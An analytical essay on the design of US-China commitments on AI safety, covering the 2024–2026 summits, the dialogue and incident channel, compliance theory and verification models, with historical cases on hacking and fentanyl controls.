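# Design features that make US-China commitments on AI safety implementable

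## What the two governments have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2024 their governments have talked on and off about AI's dangers. They have promised that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons and, as of November 2026, stay involved in other military decisions. They have also promised that officials will meet about AI and that each side will have a way to alert the other when an AI system causes a serious incident. None of these promises is a treaty. Most are a sentence or two long, some exist only in remarks by American officials, and the two governments have published almost nothing about how anyone would carry them out.

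### Basic terms

A *commitment* is a promise by one government to another, legally binding or not, to do or refrain from doing something. *Implementation* is the domestic steps a government takes to carry out the promise, through rules, staff, money and orders. *Compliance* is behaviour that matches the words of the commitment, whatever the cause. *Effectiveness* is how far the commitment reduces the problem that prompted it.

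Implementation, compliance and effectiveness don't always occur together. Suppose two governments promise that companies will test every powerful AI model before releasing it. One government passes a law and hires inspectors, but a company releases an untested model anyway, so that country has implemented the commitment without complying with it. The other government does nothing, but its companies test their models because customers insist on it, so that country complies without having implemented anything. If the tests in both countries miss a dangerous ability, both can comply fully with a commitment that has no effect.

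*Verification* is how one side checks whether the other is complying. *Enforcement* means the penalties for a breach, whether the other side imposes them or a rule triggers them.

Companies produce an AI model in a *training run*, in which many thousands of chips process huge amounts of text, images or other data, often for weeks or months, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A later run that substantially changes an existing model also counts as a training run. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A *safety test*, or evaluation, is a structured check for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Testers might give a model a practice computer network and see whether it can break in and whether it honestly reports what it did.

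### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The US and China held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Joe Biden. Each side published its own summary of the meeting. The American one described the discussion as "candid and constructive", the Chinese one as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". According to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks produced no joint statement, shared project or framework of rules. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on chips. Both sides signalled that they wanted to keep talking, but they made no commitments on AI.

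Six months later, in November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The White House announced that both had affirmed the need for humans to keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes by itself. Scholars in China treat the point as settled. In the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls for extending the commitment to other nuclear powers and adding detailed, operational frameworks for assessing and controlling the risks, since the Lima statement has little operational detail.

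The promise may also not have required either government to change what it was doing. If neither military ever meant to let software order a nuclear strike, both governments have complied since the day they made the promise, without having to write a rule or issue an order.

### Beijing, May 2026

Formal talks on AI risk then stopped for about two years. According mainly to Chinese statements, the two governments agreed to resume them during President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments, the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP (2026) reported. Guo gave no agenda. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May recorded agreement on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but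 Geopolitechs noted that by 19 May the White House had still not formally announced an AI dialogue.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked "AI protocols" among the trip's three most important achievements and said their aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were hard for two competing countries to discuss, then said "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

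On 24 September 2026, Chinese commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong said that China and the United States had held "their first dialogue on AI" at a recent round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva, but this dialogue is the first in a new series. Diplomats and national security officials ran the Geneva talks, while the 2026 dialogue falls under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

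### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit of 23–25 September produced the only AI commitments of 2026 that both governments have put in writing. Each government recorded them in its own text, in nearly identical words.

The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on 25 September. As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it says the two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in order "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange to occur by November 2026. The two countries also agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Trump administration calls advanced AI "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he says makes it sound fake.

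The Chinese text is the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In it, the two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the same purpose as in the American text. The next round is to take place "in November 2026", whereas the American text has "by" November 2026, and the channel is for "AI incidents". The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout. A closing paragraph records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but does not mention AI.

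Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what notifications each side would give the other. The specialists in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the channel would still need technical staff, a threshold for alerts, and domestic laws requiring companies to report incidents.

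The leaders' statements around the summit suggest how much each wanted from it. At the White House, Xi called for AI development that is "always under human control" (DNA India, *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*). Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", and said of American technology, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). These remarks suggest that Washington had agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel but did not intend to accept limits on what American companies build.

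Details were slow to follow. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the department in charge, according to a brief item in Chinese, 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is the closest either government has come in public to a joint position on testing before release. But Bessent was describing an expected exchange of methods, and neither side has promised to test any models.

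### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during that year's APEC summit. In the Chinese readout, the main statement on AI is Xi's alone. He said that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against safety risks and should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the readout, both sides also pledged greater cooperation on AI and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The United States had not published its own account by 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

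US officials made the larger claims after they returned home. On 20 November Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he described a narrower shared position, that "no major military operation should be launched" without human involvement. The Straits Times reported both versions in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version covers far more decisions than the second, and it is unclear which one Xi accepted because, according to the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement.

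Trump went further the same day, telling the White House press corps, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details on what the guardrails would look like, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported Trump as saying only that the two countries "could work together" on safeguards, not that they had agreed to do so.

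In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, showed that a written text was possible by issuing a joint declaration on nuclear risk. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing the danger. The United States and China may not yet have found words on military AI that both could accept, or one of them may have preferred to have none. The public record does not show which, and the two explanations would have different implications for anyone trying to turn Bessent's sentence into an order to commanders.

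### Since Shenzhen

The SI Dialogue's only confirmed meeting was in September, a few days before the summit that formally established it. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led that round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The report said the next round would be on 27 November, with preparations again made through the trade talks. In early December, it was still unclear whether the November round had taken place.

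The next opportunity for an AI agreement is the summit of the G20, the group of large economies, on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Miami. The State Department announced on 12 November that Xi would attend, though Beijing had not yet confirmed it, according to La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026). Trump told Fox News that Xi was coming and that the two would meet there, the Russian outlet Вести.ru reported on 5 December in *Трамп*. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. The G20 itself looks unlikely to agree on anything about AI, since the United States has asked the group not to govern it, as Stan reported. Anything new would more probably come from the two presidents' own meeting, but neither government has announced an AI text for it.

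The table marks what the two governments have made public about each item. A "no" under verification matters more for some items than for others. Both governments know whether a meeting took place, but neither can easily see whether a human officer approved a strike that the other side's software proposed.

| Item | Where the words are | Scope | Responsible body | Verification | Consequence of breach |
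|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Separate written readouts | No commitment made | Yes, for the talks | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Human control of nuclear weapons use, November 2024 | White House statement | Partly | No | No | No |
| Agreement to start an AI dialogue, May 2026 | Chinese ministry briefing; US officials' remarks | No | No | No | No |
| SI Dialogue, September 2026 | Written, by both sides | Partly: "risks and benefits" | Partly: trade negotiators | No | No |
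| Incident channel, September 2026 | Written, by both sides | No: "incident" undefined | No | No | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's remarks | Partly: two different versions | No | No | No |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's remarks | No | No | No | No |

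## Why states keep or break agreements

Almost none of the promises the two governments have made on AI come with inspections or penalties. How much that matters depends on why governments keep promises, which scholars have debated since the early 1990s. One camp holds that governments mostly intend to do what they agreed and fall short because the wording is vague or they lack the means. The other holds that governments readily keep promises that require little of them but need a reason to keep those that require more.

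### Breaches without bad faith

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, made the best-known case that states tend to keep their agreements. They conceded that nobody can measure how often states do so. Iraq, for example, had invaded Iran and Kuwait but had always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate. They therefore treated the tendency to comply as a working assumption and gave three reasons for it. Officials have no time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every promise, so they follow the existing rule. Governments seldom sign terms that go against their interests. An official who wants to break a treaty openly also has to win over colleagues who feel bound by it.

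Chayes and Chayes thought that deliberate cheating was rare and that unclear wording caused compliance problems more often. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars along the "periphery" of their territory. Moscow put some as far as 400 kilometres inside the border, which was arguably allowed, and Washington did not react. Moscow then built another near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, which most observers considered a clear violation. Some thought the earlier American silence had encouraged it.

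Governments also promise things they lack the means to deliver. A government can obey a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests just by restraining itself, but to cut sulphur emissions it has to change what power companies and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors and money. Even rich states fail at this, as when American and West German firms supplied Iraq's nuclear weapons programme despite their governments' export controls. A promise about AI models resembles the sulphur case, since companies train most of them.

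The remedies that follow from this diagnosis are clearer rules, technical help and regular consultation. Chayes and Chayes also defended starting with modest commitments. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that required little beyond cooperation on research and policy. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase them out completely. People who hope the SI Dialogue will grow into something firmer have a similar progression in mind.

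Chayes and Chayes also gave a real example of compliance without effectiveness. Members of the whaling convention stayed within their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### How binding, how exact and who decides

Vague wording is only one of the weaknesses an agreement can have on paper. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues separated three dimensions of an agreement's design:

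- *Obligation* is how strongly the promise binds, from a statement of hope to a duty under international law.
- *Precision* is how exactly the words define what the parties must, may or must not do.
- *Delegation* is how far the parties let a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes.

An agreement can be high on one and low on another. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is not legally binding, yet Chayes and Chayes counted human-rights texts of this kind among the catalysts of the revolutions in Eastern Europe. The September 2026 texts on AI are low on all three.

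More precision does not always help. The North Atlantic Treaty has lasted for decades on general language because its members broadly trust one another to apply it. The United States has preferred detail in agreements with rivals. The 1963 test ban ran to two or three pages, whereas START, the later treaty on cutting long-range nuclear weapons, was the size of a telephone book. But a long list of forbidden acts implies that anything not on it is allowed, and few people can master a treaty as long as START.

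The Reagan administration's missile-defence programme shows the weakness of a precise rule without an outside judge. To test space-based defences without breaking the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the administration set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to review each test against detailed internal rules. The unit applied them conscientiously. But the rules were classified, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and they often depended on features, such as limited power, that an outsider could not necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes doubted that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. A government that certified its own AI companies under unpublished rules would put the other government in the position the Soviets were in.

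### The selection problem

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that states usually comply with their agreements, but argued that this may reflect which agreements they choose, since governments avoid those they expect to break. They illustrated this with a school board member who has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

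How hard a treaty is to keep depends on its *depth*, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues argued that deeper agreements need stronger punishment, and illustrated this with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from complying. A cut of 5 percent holds if each side will answer a violation with two periods of high tariffs. Even a threat to abandon the agreement forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

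The evidence Downs and colleagues draw from arms control fits this reasoning fairly well. The first two US-Soviet agreements on long-range missiles required little of either side. The first froze launchers at about the numbers each side already had or was building, and the second, SALT II, left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues also noted that most of the emissions cuts under the Montreal Protocol, the managerial camp's favourite example, came before ratification. In world trade, by contrast, governments accepted deeper obligations in the 1990s and, in the same negotiations, made retaliation against violators nearly automatic.

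The treaties that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut long-range arsenals by about a third are the awkward cases for Downs and colleagues, because the cuts were deep and the treaties had no formal penalties. Their reply was that the cuts look deep only against the plans of a Soviet system that was disappearing. That is partly convincing, but the intermediate-range treaty dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

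Some governments knowingly break agreements. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons each when the limit was 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often secretly. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after promising not to. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), it took defectors to expose the programme because the convention banning such weapons has no inspections.

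The selection problem applies to any list of agreements that two governments have kept, including those between the United States and China. A long record of compliance may show only that neither side asked for much, as may be true of the Lima promise on nuclear weapons. Cases in which a government gave up something it was doing or firmly planned to do are better evidence, but they still require a rough estimate of what it would have done without the agreement.

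Sceptics of arms control face the same difficulty. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) reviews a century of American experience, and the book's foreword describes the results as "predictably disadvantageous for the United States". Establishing that would also require knowing how the United States would have fared without agreements.

### What 224 studies found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, made the first systematic attempt to pool the statistical evidence on treaties. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records for studies that quantified a treaty's effect, according to the lead researcher's summary published by Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224, converted the results to a common scale so that effects on child labour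 and pollution could be analysed together, and combined the 82 better studies.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few seemed to do harm. For these other fields, the researchers compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight bodies, transparency rules, and enforcement, such as fines or expulsion. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that only enforcement was associated with better results. Effects were also larger when measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. The researchers took this as a sign that negotiating and signing change behaviour more than the later legal steps do, which gives the managerial camp some support.

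How far this carries over to a deal between Washington and Beijing is uncertain. The review's original plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), would have included agreements between two states, but the finished review covers only treaties among three or more. Each member of a large treaty can leave punishment to the others, whereas in a two-party deal the injured side knows who broke the promise and can retaliate itself, so a formal penalty clause may add less.

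Researchers cannot assign treaties to countries at random, so the selection problem applies here too. Governments may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is, or they may insist on them where the temptation to cheat is greatest, which would make it look less effective. The "no measurable effect" category also includes both treaties that failed and treaties that researchers have barely studied. The finding is a reason to take enforcement seriously, but it does not show how much difference a penalty would make to a US-China commitment on AI.

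### How often must cheating be caught?

A simple model suggests that the finding that transparency rules made no difference may not count against verification. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observed that research on international institutions has relied heavily since the mid-1980s on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or cheat.

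Suppose two governments have made a commitment. Each year, both receive a payoff R if both comply. A government that secretly cheats while the other complies receives a larger payoff, T. If the agreement collapses, each receives a payoff P, which is smaller than R. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's, and let p be the chance that the other side detects cheating in any one year. Once the other side detects cheating, it abandons the agreement for good.

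A government that always complies receives R this year, d × R next year, d² × R the year after, and so on. The total is R/(1 − d).

Call the value of cheating V. The cheat gains T this year. Next year, with probability p, the other side has caught it and it receives P from then on, which is worth P/(1 − d). With probability 1 − p nobody has noticed, and the cheat is back where it started, with prospects worth V. So:

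V = T + d × [p × P/(1 − d) + (1 − p) × V]

Solving for V and requiring that compliance be worth at least as much gives the condition for keeping the commitment:

R/(1 − d) ≥ [T + d × p × P/(1 − d)] / [1 − d(1 − p)]

Rearranged to show the chance of detection needed, this becomes:

p ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / [d(R − P)]

With illustrative payoffs of R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, a patient government (d = 0.9) will comply if the yearly chance of detection is at least about 11 percent. An impatient one (d = 0.5) will comply only if detection is certain. The table shows the results for other values of T.

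| Payoff from cheating (T) | d = 0.9 | d = 0.7 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.6% | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 11% | 43% | 100% |
| 10 | 39% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 25 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

*Yearly chance of detection needed for compliance, with R = 3 and P = 1. "Impossible" means that even certain detection is not enough.*

The top row represents the shallow agreement Downs and colleagues had in mind. Cheating gains so little that almost any monitoring will deter it, and observers will record excellent compliance. Further down the table, compliance requires stronger monitoring and penalties. A penalty that lowers P from 1 to −1 halves the required chance of detection throughout the table. It also makes compliance possible at T = 10 and d = 0.7, provided the chance of detection is at least 75 percent.

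No amount of monitoring can deter a state from cheating if it loses nothing by being caught. That may be why transparency rules on their own had so little effect in the treaties Hoffman and colleagues reviewed.

The payoffs are invented, so the percentages mean little by themselves. The model also leaves out false alarms, which real monitoring produces. A government that withdrew at the first alarm would eventually end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

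### Why governments refuse inspectors

Inspections raise the chance of detecting cheating, but governments often refuse them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains that an inspector who can confirm that a military base holds no forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If detecting cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected side can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would gain from one.

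Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Both governments would have been better off with a verified deal.

Some weapons avoid the problem because a rival can count them from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces, and Coe and Vaynman point out that spies could follow the building of a battleship without inspectors. This explanation is slightly at odds with the cheating on naval limits that Downs and colleagues describe, since the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Perhaps spies could count ships more easily than they could measure their tonnage.

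The trade-off between verification and secrecy depends partly on the activity and the country. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are few, large and slow to produce it, so inspectors can monitor them without seeing much else. Turning the material into a bomb is quick and could happen on many military bases, so a ban on that step would need far more intrusive checks. Where the press is free and private firms own the sites, an inspection exposes less because outsiders already know a good deal. A state that keeps more secrets in the same buildings risks exposing more. Equal inspection rights may therefore be riskier for China than for the United States, although American AI companies also have trade secrets to protect.

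Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later extended the argument to *dual-use* technology, which has both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily an observer can distinguish the two uses, and how widely the armed forces and the economy rely on the technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more about a state's military and economy when the technology is widespread. Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, and states have signed many agreements on them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, but the technology is fairly confined, so states can tolerate close inspection. Drones and cyber weapons rely on technology that is widespread and whose military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and agreements on such technologies have almost always failed.

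Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, treats the computing used to train frontier models as an intermediate case. A large cluster of chips is a visible industrial site that draws a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, research and military programmes. Better instruments will not necessarily ease the tension between detecting violations and protecting secrets. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that small satellites and AI can improve both the detection of violations and the collection of secrets.

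Domestic politics, as well as secrecy, can keep states from agreeing on inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of verification, treats both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that inspections were needed to police. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics is so difficult only because the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is usually severe, which leaves governments unable to offer what the other side's hawks demand. But the need to protect secrets hardly explains, by itself, why the two sides were four inspections a year apart.

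### If the first to advanced AI wins everything

Some people in both countries may believe that whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced AI will gain an irreversible lead. In the repeated game, this belief raises T, the payoff from cheating, because one successful act of cheating could win the whole contest. It also lowers d, the weight a government gives to next year. A government that would otherwise weigh next year at 0.9, but sees a one-in-four chance that the race will be settled for good before then, should weigh it at about 0.68. With T still at 5, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 11 percent to 48 percent. If T also rises to 25, even certain detection is not enough, because the other side can respond only after the cheater has won.

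Coe and Vaynman reach a more hopeful result, that if inspections exposed no secrets, some level of monitoring would support a deal however great the temptation to cheat. They assume that the agreement would not slow the monitoring side's response. That assumption is doubtful for a limit on AI development. A country that discovers a violation after holding back its own training for a year has lost that year. A commitment only to give notice of large training runs would not cause this delay, because both sides keep building.

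This is why Daley considers mutual warning more plausible than a cap on what either side may build. But he says both governments must doubt that a small lead would last. If the leader is confident that its lead will last, the side that is behind will welcome warning, but the leader will have no reason to give it, however good the monitoring.

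## Scope: what exactly is promised

Suppose two governments promise to "promote the safe development of AI". An official told to carry this out would not know which ministry should act, what it should do or when it should finish. Neither government could show that the other had fallen short. Clear wording lets officials turn a promise into orders and lets others check whether it was kept, though it doesn't make a government willing to keep it.

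### A test for the wording

Officials can carry out a commitment as written if it has four features:

- *A named actor.* The text gives the job to a particular ministry, agency or office-holder, so that reporters and the other government know whom to ask.
- *An observable act.* The actor must do, or stop doing, something that outsiders can see, such as publishing a rule or holding a meeting. A motive or a general aim does not count.
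- *A date.* There is a day after which the act is late. A ban can simply apply at once.
- *Terms defined alike in both languages.* A Chinese official and an American one, each reading their own text, would sort the same cases in the same way.

The test lets a reader check how precise a single sentence is. It does not measure whether a promise is worth having. A government can pass it by promising something trivial, and the Helsinki Final Act did some good even though most of its language would fail.

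### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

In September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama promised that their governments would not hack into computers to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property, or "knowingly support" anyone who did, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015). The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same English sentence. It also has a wider version that is not limited to hacking and would cover, for example, bribing an employee to copy files. In that version, however, the two countries only "affirm" that states "should not" do such things.

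The pledge names the two governments as its actors and needs no date. Its weakness is that it defines the prohibited act partly by intent. A company can see that someone has entered its network and copied files, but not why. Both governments spy for national security, and the phrase about intent left them free to continue.

The stolen files often don't settle the question either. The American security company FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Its report, *Redline Drawn* (2016), describes frequent thefts of material, such as navigation technology, that could be equally useful to an army, a spy agency or a manufacturer. Without knowing who used the data, FireEye could not say for certain which kind of spying it was. It was as hard to establish that the Chinese government did "knowingly support" a theft, because the hackers included soldiers,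 contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and it was often unclear which of them the government directed.

Another promise in the same document passes the test easily. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on cybercrime, co-chaired on the US side by the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General. A minister-level official would lead the Chinese side, which would include four named bodies, among them the Ministry of State Security. The first meeting was due by the end of 2015, with two a year after that, so anyone could check on 1 January 2016 whether the first had taken place.

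### Why the break-ins fell

The number of break-ins did fall, from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FireEye figures reported in FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that American security executives and government advisers thought Beijing appeared to be keeping its word.

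The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. FireEye's monthly figures began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. They dropped again just before Xi's visit, possibly because someone in China wanted to spare him bad publicity in Washington.

FireEye attributed most of the change to other causes. Xi was centralizing control of the military's hackers, and his anti-corruption campaign targeted officers who used state resources for their own ends. Security researchers had also publicly exposed Chinese operations, notably in FireEye's 2013 report on a military hacking unit. In May 2014, about when the decline began, the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some in the Obama administration saw the decline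 as vindication of their approach. In the weeks before the 2015 summit, newspapers also reported that Washington was preparing sanctions.

Part of the fall may reflect better concealment, because FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, mostly through its own customers and investigations. It described the remaining activity as less frequent but more focused and still successful. Between the pledge and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. The evidence suggests that the fall began before the pledge, though the pledge may have prolonged it.

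In December 2018 the US government accused China of breaking the pledge. In the speech *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein announced the indictment of two men who he alleged had worked with the Ministry of State Security. They were accused of breaking into firms that store and manage other companies' data, and through them reaching clients in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein said that this activity "violates the commitment". As evidence of the motive, he noted that many of the victims worked in the ten industries that China's Made in China 2025 plan promotes. That suggests a commercial motive, but a telecommunications company is also an obvious target for ordinary espionage. The Ministry of State Security was one of the four Chinese bodies named for the dialogue on fighting cybercrime.

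Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, since neither government trusts the other to judge intent. Negotiators could have banned an act that victims can recognise, such as any state break-in at a firm that manages other companies' data, whatever the motive. Such a ban would have been much easier to check, but much harder to sign because both countries' spies would have lost targets.

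### Fentanyl: a clear promise with a limited effect

China's 2019 decision to control fentanyl as a class is an example of a promise that passes all four parts of the test. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. It was linked to more than 18,000 overdose deaths in the United States in 2016, according to NPR's *China To Close Loophole On Fentanyl After U.S. Calls For Opioid Action* (2019).

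China already controlled more than two dozen fentanyl variants and ingredients, but it reviewed them one at a time, and chemists kept inventing new ones, a loophole described by the New York Times (quoted in Conduit Street, *China Bans All Fentanyl Variants to Help Stem Tide of Drugs*, 2019). *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs as controlled substance* (Mcneil and Kinetz, 2019) reported that US officials had long asked China to control the whole class.

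On 1 April 2019, China's Ministry of Public Security, National Health Commission and National Medical Products Administration announced that they would control fentanyl-related substances as a class from 1 May (Zhang 2019, *China to add fentanyl to controlled narcotics list*). The definition, reproduced in UNODC's *China* (2019), covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more listed changes to the molecule. One such change replaces a cluster of atoms called the N-propionyl group with another of the same general type. Chemists in Wuhan and Washington would classify a sample the same way. A new variant that fits the definition is also controlled from the day someone invents it.

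China had therefore implemented the commitment once the rule took effect, whether or not the rule reduced American deaths. A spokesman for the White House drug-policy office pointed out at the time, in an article that Conduit Street quotes, that the ban did not cover every *precursor* (a chemical from which producers make the drug).

Producers had already shown that they could switch precursors. China controlled two of them, NPP and 4ANPP, from 1 February 2018, according to *China Announces Scheduling Controls On Two Fentanyl Precursor Chemicals* (2018) from the DEA, the US drug enforcement agency. DEA slides describe a new method that followed, which used 4-AP instead of NPP. In late 2018 and early 2019, the International Narcotics Control Board reported 32 notifications of 4-AP, totalling 30 kilograms, enough to make 57 kilograms of fentanyl. The shipments came from China, Hong Kong, the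 Netherlands, Singapore and India and were bound for Mexico, some with labels such as "gifts" and "glass bottles".

After May 2019, direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell sharply, while Mexican criminal groups made more of the drug from Chinese chemicals. American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. The drug-policy scholar Vanda Felbab-Brown had told NPR that if China stopped supplying fentanyl, others would step in, most obviously India.

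China promised to control fentanyl-type drugs, and its 2019 rule did so. But the promise covered only one stage of the supply chain, so the trade could switch to uncontrolled precursors without breaching the rule. The deaths do not prove that the rule was useless, because nobody knows how many people would have died if Chinese sellers had kept mailing the finished drug.

A rule on AI could have the same gap. If it applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, companies might get similar abilities by improving a smaller model. Its drafters have to work out what companies would switch to.

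### "No major military operation" without a human

In Bessent's narrower account, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched" without human involvement. That wording fails every part of the test. It doesn't specify whether the human must be a president, a commander or the person at the console. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough.

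Suppose a program proposes 200 targets and an officer approves the whole list in one minute, or a general approves a campaign on Monday and drones choose their own targets until Friday. A human is involved in both cases, so either government could claim to have complied. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack on a power grid would count as a military operation, or whether the rule would apply to a missile defence system that has to fire within seconds.

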